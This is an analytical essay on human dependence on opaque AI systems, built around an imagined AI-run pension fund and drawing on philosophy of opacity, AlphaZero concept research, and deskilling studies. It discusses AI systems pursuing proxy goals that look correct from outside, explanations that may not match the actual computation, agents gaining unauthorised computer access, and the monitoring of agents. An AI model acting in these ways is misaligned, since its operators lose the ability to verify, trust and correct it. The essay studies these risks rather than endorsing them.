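# Depending on AI systems that people cannot understand, in an economy that no longer needs human work

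## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence systems may come to do nearly all of a society's productive work and make many of its decisions, while people remain unable to follow how those systems reason. People would then depend on these systems in an economy that no longer needs their labour. Whether they could live safely like that depends largely on whether they could still establish that the systems pursue the goals their operators intend.

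In an imagined example, a country pays its retired citizens from a single public fund. Fifteen years ago the national pension agency handed the fund to an AI system, which now decides what to buy and sell, how much to hold in reserve and how high contributions should be. The fund earns more than it ever did under human managers, and every pension has arrived on time. When an official asks why the system sold the fund's forestry holdings in March, it writes a clear two-page explanation. She cannot tell whether the reasons in it are the ones that led to the sale, because the sale resulted from trillions of arithmetical steps that nobody at the agency can connect to the explanation. The agency's own analysts have retired, and it did not replace them.

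Nothing in the case suggests that the fund is in trouble, but the officials would see the same reports and punctual payments if the system were working towards something that would ruin the fund in thirty years. They might be unable to tell until the fund was ruined.

### Models, weights and training

A system of this kind runs on a model, a mathematical function that takes in text or other data and returns an output, such as the next word of a sentence or an order to sell. The model's weights, which are numbers, determine the function, and a large model has many billions of them. To produce an output, a computer turns the input into numbers, combines them with the weights by multiplication and addition through many layers, and turns the result into words or actions. Anyone who has the file of weights therefore has a complete description of the model and could in principle redo every multiplication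 by hand, but would not find a line in the file that reads like a rule about forestry.

A computer sets the weights through training, so nobody chooses them one by one. In the first stage, the model receives passages from a very large body of text and predicts how each one continues. A formula called the loss measures the prediction's error, and the computer shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. The grader may be a person, an automatic test or another model. The computer then adjusts the weights to make behaviour like the high-scoring attempts more likely. A developer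 preparing a model for the pension agency might run it through simulated markets and award points whenever the simulated fund stays solvent.

A system pursues a goal, in the sense used here, when its actions tend to bring about a certain outcome across a wide range of circumstances, including those in which the usual route to that outcome is closed. This does not imply that the system has feelings or wishes. The developer writes the scoring rule used in training, and training produces whichever set of weights happens to score well under it. Suppose that in every simulated market, the trades that keep pensions payable for forty years also keep the reported balance high. A model that pursues solvency and a model that pursues the reported balance would then earn the same score, so which one emerges depends on details of the training that nobody directly controls.

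The agency might begin everything it sends the system with the instruction "Keep the fund able to pay every pension it has promised." That sentence records what the agency wants, but it is an input, like the day's bond prices, and the weights determine what the model does with it. Developers also write documents describing how a model ought to behave. Even when they train the model on those documents, nobody can tell from the stated intentions what the training produced.

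An official who wants to know more about the forestry sale could read the model's chain of thought, which is the working that many models write out before they answer or act. It might run to several pages on timber prices and interest rates, but it may not reflect the computation that produced the sale. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A researcher might look for a pattern of numbers inside the model that appears whenever a borrower is close to default, alter the pattern, and see whether the model's orders change.

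### Three questions about the same system

The operator of a system is the company, agency or person who deploys it and sets its task. In the imagined country, the operator is the pension agency. The developer is the firm that trained the model, and it may be separate from the operator, perhaps in another country. The public is everyone the system affects, here the contributors, the pensioners and the taxpayers who would have to cover a shortfall.

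Alignment is the match between the goals a system actually pursues and the goals people intend it to pursue. This definition doesn't specify whose intentions count, which causes much confusion. For the pension fund, the agency's intentions count. Verification means using evidence independent of the system's own output to establish that an answer is correct or that a goal is the intended one. An audit of the fund's bank accounts verifies that the money is there, but the two-page explanation of the forestry sale isn't verification by itself, even if it sounds sensible.

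People who ask whether they can trust the pension system may be asking any of these:

- Was this output correct?
- Does the system pursue its operator's goal?
- Does that goal serve the public?

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. The forestry sale may have been the right decision at the right price even if the system was pursuing a high reported balance, because this year that goal and the agency's intended goal both favoured selling. A system that pursues exactly what the agency intends can still misjudge a recession and lose a tenth of the fund. A perfectly aligned system can also do harm because of what the agency asks of it. If a minister orders the fund to prop up the price of government bonds until the election, and the agency passes the order on, the system may carry it out very well at the pensioners' expense.

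They also require different evidence. Returns and payments are evidence of whether the decisions were correct, although a pension's full results take decades to appear. They are only weak evidence of the system's goal, because several goals would have produced the same record. It is for parliaments, courts and voters to judge whether the agency's own goal is good, and no examination of the model could show that it is.

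In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base a theory of growth on the difficulty of checking. In their model, the cost of having a machine do a task falls steadily as computing power grows, but the cost of checking the result does not, because checking depends on human time and experience. The gap therefore widens between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify. They expect firms to deploy unverified systems because doing so is profitable for each firm, and they expect some of the output to meet every measurable target while violating an intention that nobody measured. The pension system that pursues the reported balance would be an example, since its misalignment would look from outside like a run of correct decisions. They also treat alignment as needing continuing maintenance, so a finding the agency made on the day it handed over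 the fund would not remain valid for fifteen years. These conclusions are theoretical, derived from assumed cost curves, and their strength depends on whether checking stays as expensive as the economists suppose.

Departures from the operator's intention have already occurred on a smaller scale. In the summer of 2026, internal agents at OpenAI spent several days gaining unauthorised access to computers belonging to OpenAI itself and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) puts that episode first in a series of incidents involving several developers' agents, and argues that AI systems must not become more capable in ways that leave people unable to scrutinise them. If an AI system ran a pension fund towards the wrong goal, there might be no victim to raise the alarm, as there is after a break-in, until the fund was short of money.

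### The argument in four premises

The worry can now take the form of an argument.

1. People cannot follow the systems' reasoning.
2. Society cannot stop using the systems without severe loss.
3. The economy no longer needs human work.
4. No other method establishes what goals the systems pursue.

Conclusion: people's welfare rests on goals that nobody has confirmed, and people could not correct a mistake.

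Each premise rests on a concept. A system is opaque to a person who cannot know or follow the steps by which it reaches its output. There are several kinds of opacity, and a trade secret is a very different obstacle from a computation too large for anyone to grasp. Reliance is acting on a system's output without checking it oneself, and dependence is reliance that people could not end without severe harm. A post-labour economy is one in which most production needs no human work and human work earns only a small share of income. The fourth premise is about verifying goals.

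The claim that nobody has confirmed the system's goals follows only from the first and fourth premises together. The pension officials could accept a system whose reasoning they could not follow if they had a reliable test of its goals, much as patients accept drugs whose mechanism is unknown. Dependence raises the stakes, because an agency that could go back to human managers next month could treat the system as a trial.

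The premise about work overlaps with dependence, since an economy without trained fund managers has nobody to take the fund back, but it also takes away some of people's bargaining power. People who work for a living can refuse to work, and governments and employers have reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. People whose work is not needed live on what they own or what others transfer to them, and they have lost one way to force a correction. Some writers on AI call the wider process gradual disempowerment, and fear it even if no system malfunctions.

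The last clause of the conclusion, that people could not correct a mistake, does not strictly follow from the four premises. Society might be unable to give up AI systems in general but still able to give up this one. If an auditor discovered in year sixteen that the fund was short, the agency could replace the model with one from a rival developer, without bringing a human manager out of retirement. The argument needs a further premise, either that the replacement would be opaque in the same way, so that the agency would only exchange one unconfirmed goal for another, or that nobody would discover the shortage in time. Both are plausible if every available system comes out of similar training, but someone who accepts the four premises could reject them.

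The conclusion is also about what people would know and could do, and is not a prediction of harm. The pension system may do everything the agency hoped for. The complaint is like a traveller's objection to a bridge that no engineer has inspected, even though the bridge may well stand for a century.

The premises are worded absolutely, but most of them can be true to different degrees. Officials might follow some decisions and not others, and abandoning the systems might cost a country a twentieth of its income or most of it. The fourth premise, however, is a universal negative, so a single working method would disprove it. Candidates include testing how a system behaves in staged situations, reading its chain of thought, examining its internal workings (interpretability), and using other AI systems to check it.

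### How much of the work AI systems did in late 2026

The pension fund is imaginary. The closest real case in 2026 was inside the companies that build AI, where AI systems were doing a growing share of the research on their own successors. Nearly all the figures on this come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, concedes that public tests of a model's abilities cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, which is patchy.

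OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the human one. Running time is a poor guide to useful work, and the post's figures on human intervention are a better one. Over the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also still set the research priorities and decided which systems to deploy.

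In September, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. The company compiled the index from internal records such as staff messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk in having AI systems evaluate work that AI systems produced.

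Anthropic reported an even larger number in its IPO prospectus, stating that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution. Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

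One outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but warned that this figure was uncertain. It also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR for part of the reasoning.

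On these figures, the laboratories were well short of the pension agency's position, since people at the laboratories directed the work and could step in. But in an internal study, Anthropic estimated that for some teams, reading the full output of their sessions with Claude could take more than half the working week, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). Mint reports that Anthropic's automated monitors examined over a billion agent decisions in August, and that the monitoring that reviews agents' work afterwards passed about fifty cases a week to people. The volume of work can therefore make AI systems opaque even where a person could follow any single step.

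Software is also a favourable case, because a programmer can often run code and see at once whether it works. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first AI products to spread widely had output that a person could check in seconds. A pension fund's decisions take much longer to check, because its promises fall due over forty years.

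## What it means for reasoning to be beyond human understanding

The argument starts from the premise that people cannot follow the systems' reasoning, without specifying which people or what would count as following it. A pensioner who reads about the forestry sale in a newspaper, the official who holds the system's logs and the engineer who trained the model each fail to understand something different, so a remedy that helps one of them may do nothing for the others.

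### A relation between a process and a person

A system can therefore be opaque to one person and clear to another. The philosopher Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process opaque to a person at a certain time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that matter for deciding whether to accept the result. Because the definition refers to a particular time, opacity can end, as when a new accountant cannot follow a spreadsheet on Monday but understands it by Friday. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all those elements. He had in mind computer simulations, which run through so many calculations that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them.

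Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never settles what counts as an element. If the elements of a climate simulation are its results for each date, a scientist can know them all, since they appear in the output. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each addition is relevant. Durán and Formanek revise the definition by asking whether people could check the whole process by hand. Most simulations fail that test, and so does the proof that four colours are enough for any map, which required a computer to examine more than a thousand configurations. Beisbart finds this definition too narrow as well, and calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know, and to understand, why its outcomes arise.

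The forestry sale shows why the definition should include understanding separately. Suppose the sale took a trillion arithmetical steps. One official checking a step every second without stopping would need about 32,000 years. Everyone alive, sharing the work, could finish in about two minutes. They would have confirmed that the computer made no arithmetical errors, but still nobody would know why the fund had sold its forests.

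### What remains hidden when everything is published

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, identifies three sources of opacity in systems such as credit scoring and spam filters. First, a company or state may keep its method secret. Second, the method may be open to inspection, but the people inspecting it may lack the technical training to read it. The third source is machine learning itself. The philosopher Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, quotes Burrell's description of this third source as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in a very large number of dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

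A large language model can be opaque in all three ways, and the pension agency could deal with two of them. It could insist on a contract that gave it the weights, the code and the training records, and it could hire engineers who knew how to read them. The engineers would still be unable to explain the forestry sale. *Seeing without knowing*, a critique of transparency as an ideal, objects to the assumption that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it. A law that forced developers to publish their weights would end the secrecy, but it would not help the engineers understand the model's reasoning.

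Creel asks what a skilled person with full access to a program might still not know about it. She distinguishes three kinds of knowledge, any of which a person can have without the others. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules a program follows to turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on one occasion, on particular hardware with particular data.

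For a language model, the run is probably the easiest to document. The agency could record the exact text the system received, the version of the weights, the machines it ran on and the random numbers that helped pick each word. Such records can reveal faults that studying the algorithm would not. Creel's examples include cosmic rays that corrupt data aboard balloon-borne telescopes, and arrest records that pass on racial bias to the risk scores some courts use in sentencing. In the pension case, a log might show that a supplier had sent last year's timber prices, which could be enough to end the inquiry.

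The code that runs a language model is ordinary software that engineers can read and map, though like any software it can contain unnoticed errors. Creel describes cosmologists who ran the same calculation through two standard software packages and discovered coding errors previously unknown to their field.

Creel points out that a machine-learning system has two algorithms, one that does the learning and one that is learned. The learning algorithm is easy to understand, and its rule for adjusting a weight fits on one line. The difficulty is in understanding the learned algorithm, which is whatever the finished weights do. Creel's example is an image classifier made of thousands of artificial neurons, small units that combine numbers and pass on a result. Someone with the weights and an image could trace every neuron's response and predict the classification, but still not know why the network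 got the image right or how much each neuron had contributed. In *AI and the end of reason*, Papazoglou gives the public version of this worry, which is that designers know in the abstract that their systems predict the next word but cannot explain why a system produced a particular result.

### What time, tools and teaching could cure

Some reasoning is opaque only because nobody has read it. Anthropic's automated monitors, for instance, pass few of the agent decisions they examine on to people, and a person with a free afternoon could read through many of the rest. More time would cure this kind of opacity, or more staff, and the obstacle is what they cost. (The reader would of course be reading what the model wrote, which may differ from what it computed.)

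Other reasoning is too long for anyone to read. Creel argues that speed alone is not an obstacle, because a fast calculation can leave a record for people to study later, though Humphreys blames speed as well as complexity. But working through some programs by hand would take longer than a human life. Extra time would not help at that scale, but tools might. Software engineers cope with large programs by mapping the code into parts with known jobs, which works because people designed the parts. In a neural network the parts are tiny, simple and very numerous, and Creel thinks a map of them would not be enough. A useful tool would have to find larger, meaningful parts, if any exist.

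People may also lack the concepts needed to make sense of the reasoning. Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water. Nobody could find temperature or turbulence in its vast output without already having ideas of that sort. Physicists have those ideas, but a trained model might rely on a pattern for which no human has a word. Patience or a faster search would not help a reader who did not know what to look for. Teaching might help if someone could locate the concept and a human mind could grasp it. If no human mind could, the process would be essentially opaque in the strongest sense, and better tools could at most supply a simplified substitute.

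These conditions can occur together, and they look alike to an observer. For example, an official who gives up on page 900 of a log cannot tell whether reading further would have made the reasoning clear.

### Teaching grandmasters what a network had learned

Reasoning can be beyond human understanding because it is too long to follow or because it uses concepts people lack, and chess engines help show the difference. Early engines judged positions using human chess knowledge and were strong because they examined far more continuations than a player could. A grandmaster could have understood the principles and any single line, but there were too many lines to study them all. AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, learned by playing against itself without seeing human games, so any chess knowledge it has is in its weights.

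Part of that knowledge was already familiar to people. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations the network formed during training. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the unfamiliar part and tried to teach it to people.

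When AlphaZero considers a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, z. The researchers treated a concept as a direction among those numbers, which they represented by another list, v. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with a worse line it had considered, and searched for a v that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ comes from the chosen line, z⁻ₜ comes from the worse one, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up. The concept, in other words, had to be at least as strongly present all along the path AlphaZero preferred. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the sign.) They also favoured lists made up mostly of zeros, to keep each concept free of irrelevant matter.

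This gave them many candidate concepts, which they filtered twice. For each concept, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from those of human grandmasters, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. About one candidate in 57 survived both filters.

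Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted puzzles built on the surviving concepts, four puzzles to a concept. Next they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them at any stage what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
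|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then withdrew it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, and White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a bad trade by the usual values of the pieces. Without the pawn move, White would have had a losing position. The player who was taught this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

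The result is encouraging but slight. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and concede that the exercise may have primed the players to look for odd-looking moves. A comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles would have helped to settle this, but the study had none. The grandmasters also saw only concepts that a weaker network had already learned. Many of the discarded candidates may have been familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, and the study does not show how many were beyond human reach.

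It does count against the idea that whatever a machine discovers for itself must be essentially opaque to people. At least some of it seems to be learnable by some of the best players in the world, in a game with fixed rules and a long tradition of teaching by puzzles. But the researchers had no written definition to give the players, and they say that their own descriptions may not capture the concepts fully. The players learned to find more of the moves, though nobody could state the rule behind them. An official who learned in this way how the pension system manages forestry could anticipate its sales, but would struggle to explain one to a parliamentary committee.

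### Whether human reasoning is any clearer

The fund's old human managers were also opaque by Humphreys's definition. Nobody could have listed the events in a manager's brain that led to a purchase, and people often sincerely give mistaken reasons for what they did. Societies have always relied on people whose reasoning they could not inspect, so a fair objection is that opacity is no special reason to fear machines.

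Large bureaucracies seem to strengthen the objection, but their reasoning does not depend on concepts that people lack. A tax ministry's ruling may pass through thirty officials, and no one at the ministry knows everything that went into it. Humphreys notices something similar in science, where groups divide the work and no member understands the whole, but he holds that opacity in computing has very different sources. The ministry example shows one difference, which is that each official's contribution is human reasoning in ordinary words. The full reasoning may be too long for one person to read, but an inquiry with enough time can question the officials and read the files.

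Even so, the files may not explain why the ministry works as it does. Creel discusses kludges in climate models, which are local fixes that make a program work for no principled reason and that later scientists find hard to understand as part of the whole. Old ministries have many similar fixes. A ministry may still use a form that was introduced because of a fault in a filing system it scrapped decades ago, and the inquiry will find nobody who remembers the reason.

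The usual reply to the objection is that people share a psychology, can answer questions and can suffer for what they do wrong. An official judging a human manager knows from her own experience what greed, tiredness and the fear of dismissal do to people. She has no such guide to a neural network. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces than human players do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other, even though the goal of winning is the same. Language models learn from human writing and may share more of people's concepts than AlphaZero does. But shared concepts do not guarantee shared motives, since swindlers share both concepts and a psychology with the people they cheat.

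The ability to answer questions no longer separates people from machines as clearly, since the pension system will answer as many as the official asks. Creel argues that a system may contain everything needed to produce an output without containing it in the form of reasons, so an explanation may have little to do with the decision. The same can be true of a person, but the machine is easier to test. The agency can restore the system as it was on that day in March, change the timber price and see whether it still sells, which nobody can do with a fund manager. LIME, a technique that Creel describes, similarly tests a system from outside and fits a simple formula to its behaviour around one case. A doctor can use it to see which symptoms counted towards a diagnosis, though the formula only approximates what the system does in cases close to that one.

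The reply is strongest on punishment. A manager who would go to prison for fraud has a reason to follow the rules, even if nobody understands her thinking. The agency can switch a model off or have it retrained, but that prospect would restrain the model only if it had goals that shutdown would interfere with, and nobody has confirmed what its goals are. Courts can still punish the agency or the developer, which gives the people in charge a reason to be careful but doesn't make the system easier to understand.

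The reply therefore explains why people can live with opaque colleagues, but it does not show that human reasoning is transparent. It also omits how many decision makers are likely to share the same flaw. If one of two hundred fund managers has a hidden bias toward gold mines, the other 199 probably do not share it. Two hundred copies of a model have the same weights, so if a certain kind of market misleads one of them, it will probably mislead the rest at the same time.

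## Reliance, trust and dependence, and the loss of the skills to do without

People can tolerate colleagues whose reasoning they cannot follow partly because they can stop relying on them. Whether the pension officials could stop relying on their system depends on how long they have used it. If a minister ordered the agency to switch it off the following Monday in the first year, while the analysts still worked there, the agency would pay some overtime and perhaps earn a slightly lower return. In the fifteenth year, there might be nobody who could say which bonds to sell to cover that Friday's payments.

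Reliance, trust and dependence can be distinguished by how much harm it would do to stop using a system, though people tend to use the words interchangeably. People can rely on a system and still be able to stop without harm. An official who copies the system's inflation forecast into a report unchecked relies on it, even if she could get another forecast from the central bank in five minutes. Reliance becomes dependence once stopping would do severe harm. Trust is the expectation that the system will do what people are counting on it to do. It affects how dependent people let themselves become, since an agency lets its analysts go if it trusts the system but keeps paying them if it has doubts.

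Trust and dependence can exist without each other. A village with one doctor depends on him even if everyone distrusts him because they think he drinks. A driver may trust her mechanic completely without depending on him, because she could use the garage across the road. Trust can also end sooner than dependence. One bad audit could destroy the agency's trust in an afternoon, but the agency would still depend on the system until it had trained new analysts.

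### Why people rely on experts they cannot check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them, but not for all. He argues that such beliefs can still be reasonable, because a layperson has good reasons to believe something if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layperson's evidence is that the expert has done the necessary research, rather than anything about lungs. Hardwig thinks this is enough even if the layperson could never do the research, could not judge its merits and might not understand it.

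Hardwig's main argument for deferring to experts is that a person who insisted on thinking independently about everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred. He adds that if deferring were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, which he finds paradoxical. A patient who asks a second doctor about the first still has to rely on the second.

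Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper, with 99 authors, that measured the lifetime of certain short-lived particles. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 collecting data. One group then spent 60 person-years analysing about a third of the results. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, or the knowledge belongs to the community as a whole and not to any single member.

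Much of this applies to the pension system. If it is reasonable to defer to a cardiologist, the official's inability to follow the forestry sale is not enough reason to reject it. But Hardwig also says that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. For each number in the physics paper, somebody could presumably explain where it came from. In the pension case, the minister relies on the official, who relies on the developer's engineers, who rely on the model, and nobody knows whether the model's stated reasons are the ones that produced the sale.

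Hardwig also makes an exception for experts who are biased or acting in bad faith, and thinks a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to them. The official's worry that the system is pursuing some other goal falls under this exception. Hardwig thinks bias matters less among experts, because colleagues can test one another's arguments and will discover it. An AI system that outperformed every human analyst would have no human colleagues to provide this protection.

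### Evidence for choosing between experts

Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, defends the view that belief on trust can amount to knowledge. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, complains that Hardwig makes the layperson's trust sound blind. He asks how a novice could be justified in believing one of two experts who disagree, and discusses five kinds of evidence that the novice could use. The agency would face this problem if it bought a second system from a rival developer and that system advised keeping the forests.

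The official could start with the two systems' arguments. She can seldom judge an expert's premises, but she may notice that one side answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts this as a sign of expertise. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can produce them. Language models almost always produce them, whether right or wrong, so fluency is even weaker evidence about a machine. Unanswered objections might still help her choose between the two systems if they argued with each other.

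She could also see how many other experts agree. Goldman shows that this helps only if the additional experts are at least partly independent. Let H be the claim that the forests will lose value, and let X and Y be the events that two systems each predict it. Learning of both predictions multiplies the odds of H by

[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)].

If Y repeats X, it is just as likely to do so when H is false as when H is true, so the second bracket is 1 and the second prediction adds nothing. Suppose a system predicts a loss in 80% of the cases where a loss is coming and in 20% of the cases where it isn't. Starting from even odds, one prediction raises the probability of a loss to 80%. A second prediction from a fully independent system raises it to 94%, but one from a copy of the same model, given the same data, leaves it at about 80%. Models from rival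 developers are probably between these two cases, because they learn from much of the same text by similar methods.

Credentials are a less reliable guide to the abilities of AI systems than to those of people. A degree or licence lets people rely on the judgement of established experts. For AI systems, they can use test scores and, in some cases, reports from outside evaluators. But a person who passes an actuarial exam can usually do many related things that the exam did not cover, while a model with the same mark may not be able to. A credential's value also depends on the people who award it, and there will be fewer of them if fewer people learn the trade.

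Evidence about a source's interests applies fully to the companies that sell AI systems. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An official can find out how much the developer earns if her agency keeps the system, and can discount the developer's assurances accordingly. She can't find out in the same way whether the system has a goal of its own, because it has no bank account or employer to investigate.

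Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. People can judge AI systems the same way when results arrive soon enough, though a track record is better evidence of a system's competence than of its goals.

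Some reliance on AI systems is therefore as reasonable as reliance on human experts, particularly for tasks whose results soon become visible. But Hardwig and Goldman discuss what an individual should believe, not what happens to an institution that defers to experts or AI systems for fifteen years.

### How an agency loses the ability to go back

An agency can become dependent on an AI system without anyone deciding that it should. An analyst retires in the second year, and the agency leaves the post empty because the system does the work. The remaining analysts read the system's forecasts instead of making their own, and after a few years they would be slow to make one. Meanwhile the agency starts revising contribution rates every week, which no human team could have done, and spreads the fund over twenty thousand holdings instead of the four hundred the old managers kept. The treasury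 starts to plan its borrowing around the weekly figures. Bringing back every retired analyst would no longer restore the old arrangement, because none of them ever ran a fund like this one.

Suppose the agency's fallback capacity, the amount of work its own staff could take back, shrinks by 15% a year. That would happen if one analyst in ten left each year without being replaced and those who stayed became nearly 6% less proficient each year. After t years, the share left would be 0.85ᵗ. The table shows how quickly the agency would lose capacity at this rate if it began with 40 analysts.

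| Years after adoption | Fallback capacity left | Equivalent in original analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40 |
| 4 | 52% | 21 |
| 5 | 44% | 18 |
| 10 | 20% | 8 |
| 15 | 9% | 3 or 4 |

If the agency needs the equivalent of 20 analysts to keep paying pensions in an emergency, it loses that ability during the fifth year. The decline is gradual, and nothing in the agency's accounts would show when it passed that point. If the work also grows by 5% a year, the staff could cover only about 35% of it after five years. The 15% annual loss is just an illustration. An agency that kept its loss to 3% a year, by filling posts and making analysts practise, would still have 86% of its original capacity after five years.

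The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation*, an analysis of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, why practice is harder to arrange than it sounds. The designers of an automated plant usually leave a person to watch the controls and take over if something goes wrong. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may have become an inexperienced one. An inexperienced operator tends to overcorrect, which makes the process swing around its target. The operator also takes over when something unusual is happening and the job needs more skill than normal.

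Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

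Bainbridge also noticed that the first generation of people who monitored automated plants had once run them by hand. They relied on skills that their successors would never acquire, since people learn such skills by using them and seeing the results. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or training them on simulators, although a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Operators of the most reliable systems get the least practice, so those systems may need the most spending on training.

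Her paper is a short synthesis of other people's studies, with no new experiment, and it concerns machines whose workings engineers understood. Its advice on shutdown is still relevant. Bainbridge recommends shutting down automatically where that is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot simply shut down, and someone or something has to keep it stable. The pension fund is more like the aircraft, since its payments fall due every month.

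### What studies of skill have found

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The tool was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

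Before the doctors started using the tool, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they started, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the tool on, the rate was 25.3%, still no better than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less focused and less motivated when the tool was off.

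The study's design leaves room for other explanations, because patients were not randomly assigned to the first or second period. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, so they did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. Busier doctors may have missed more adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

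A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

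| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the trial was small, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The experienced group's results are also consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

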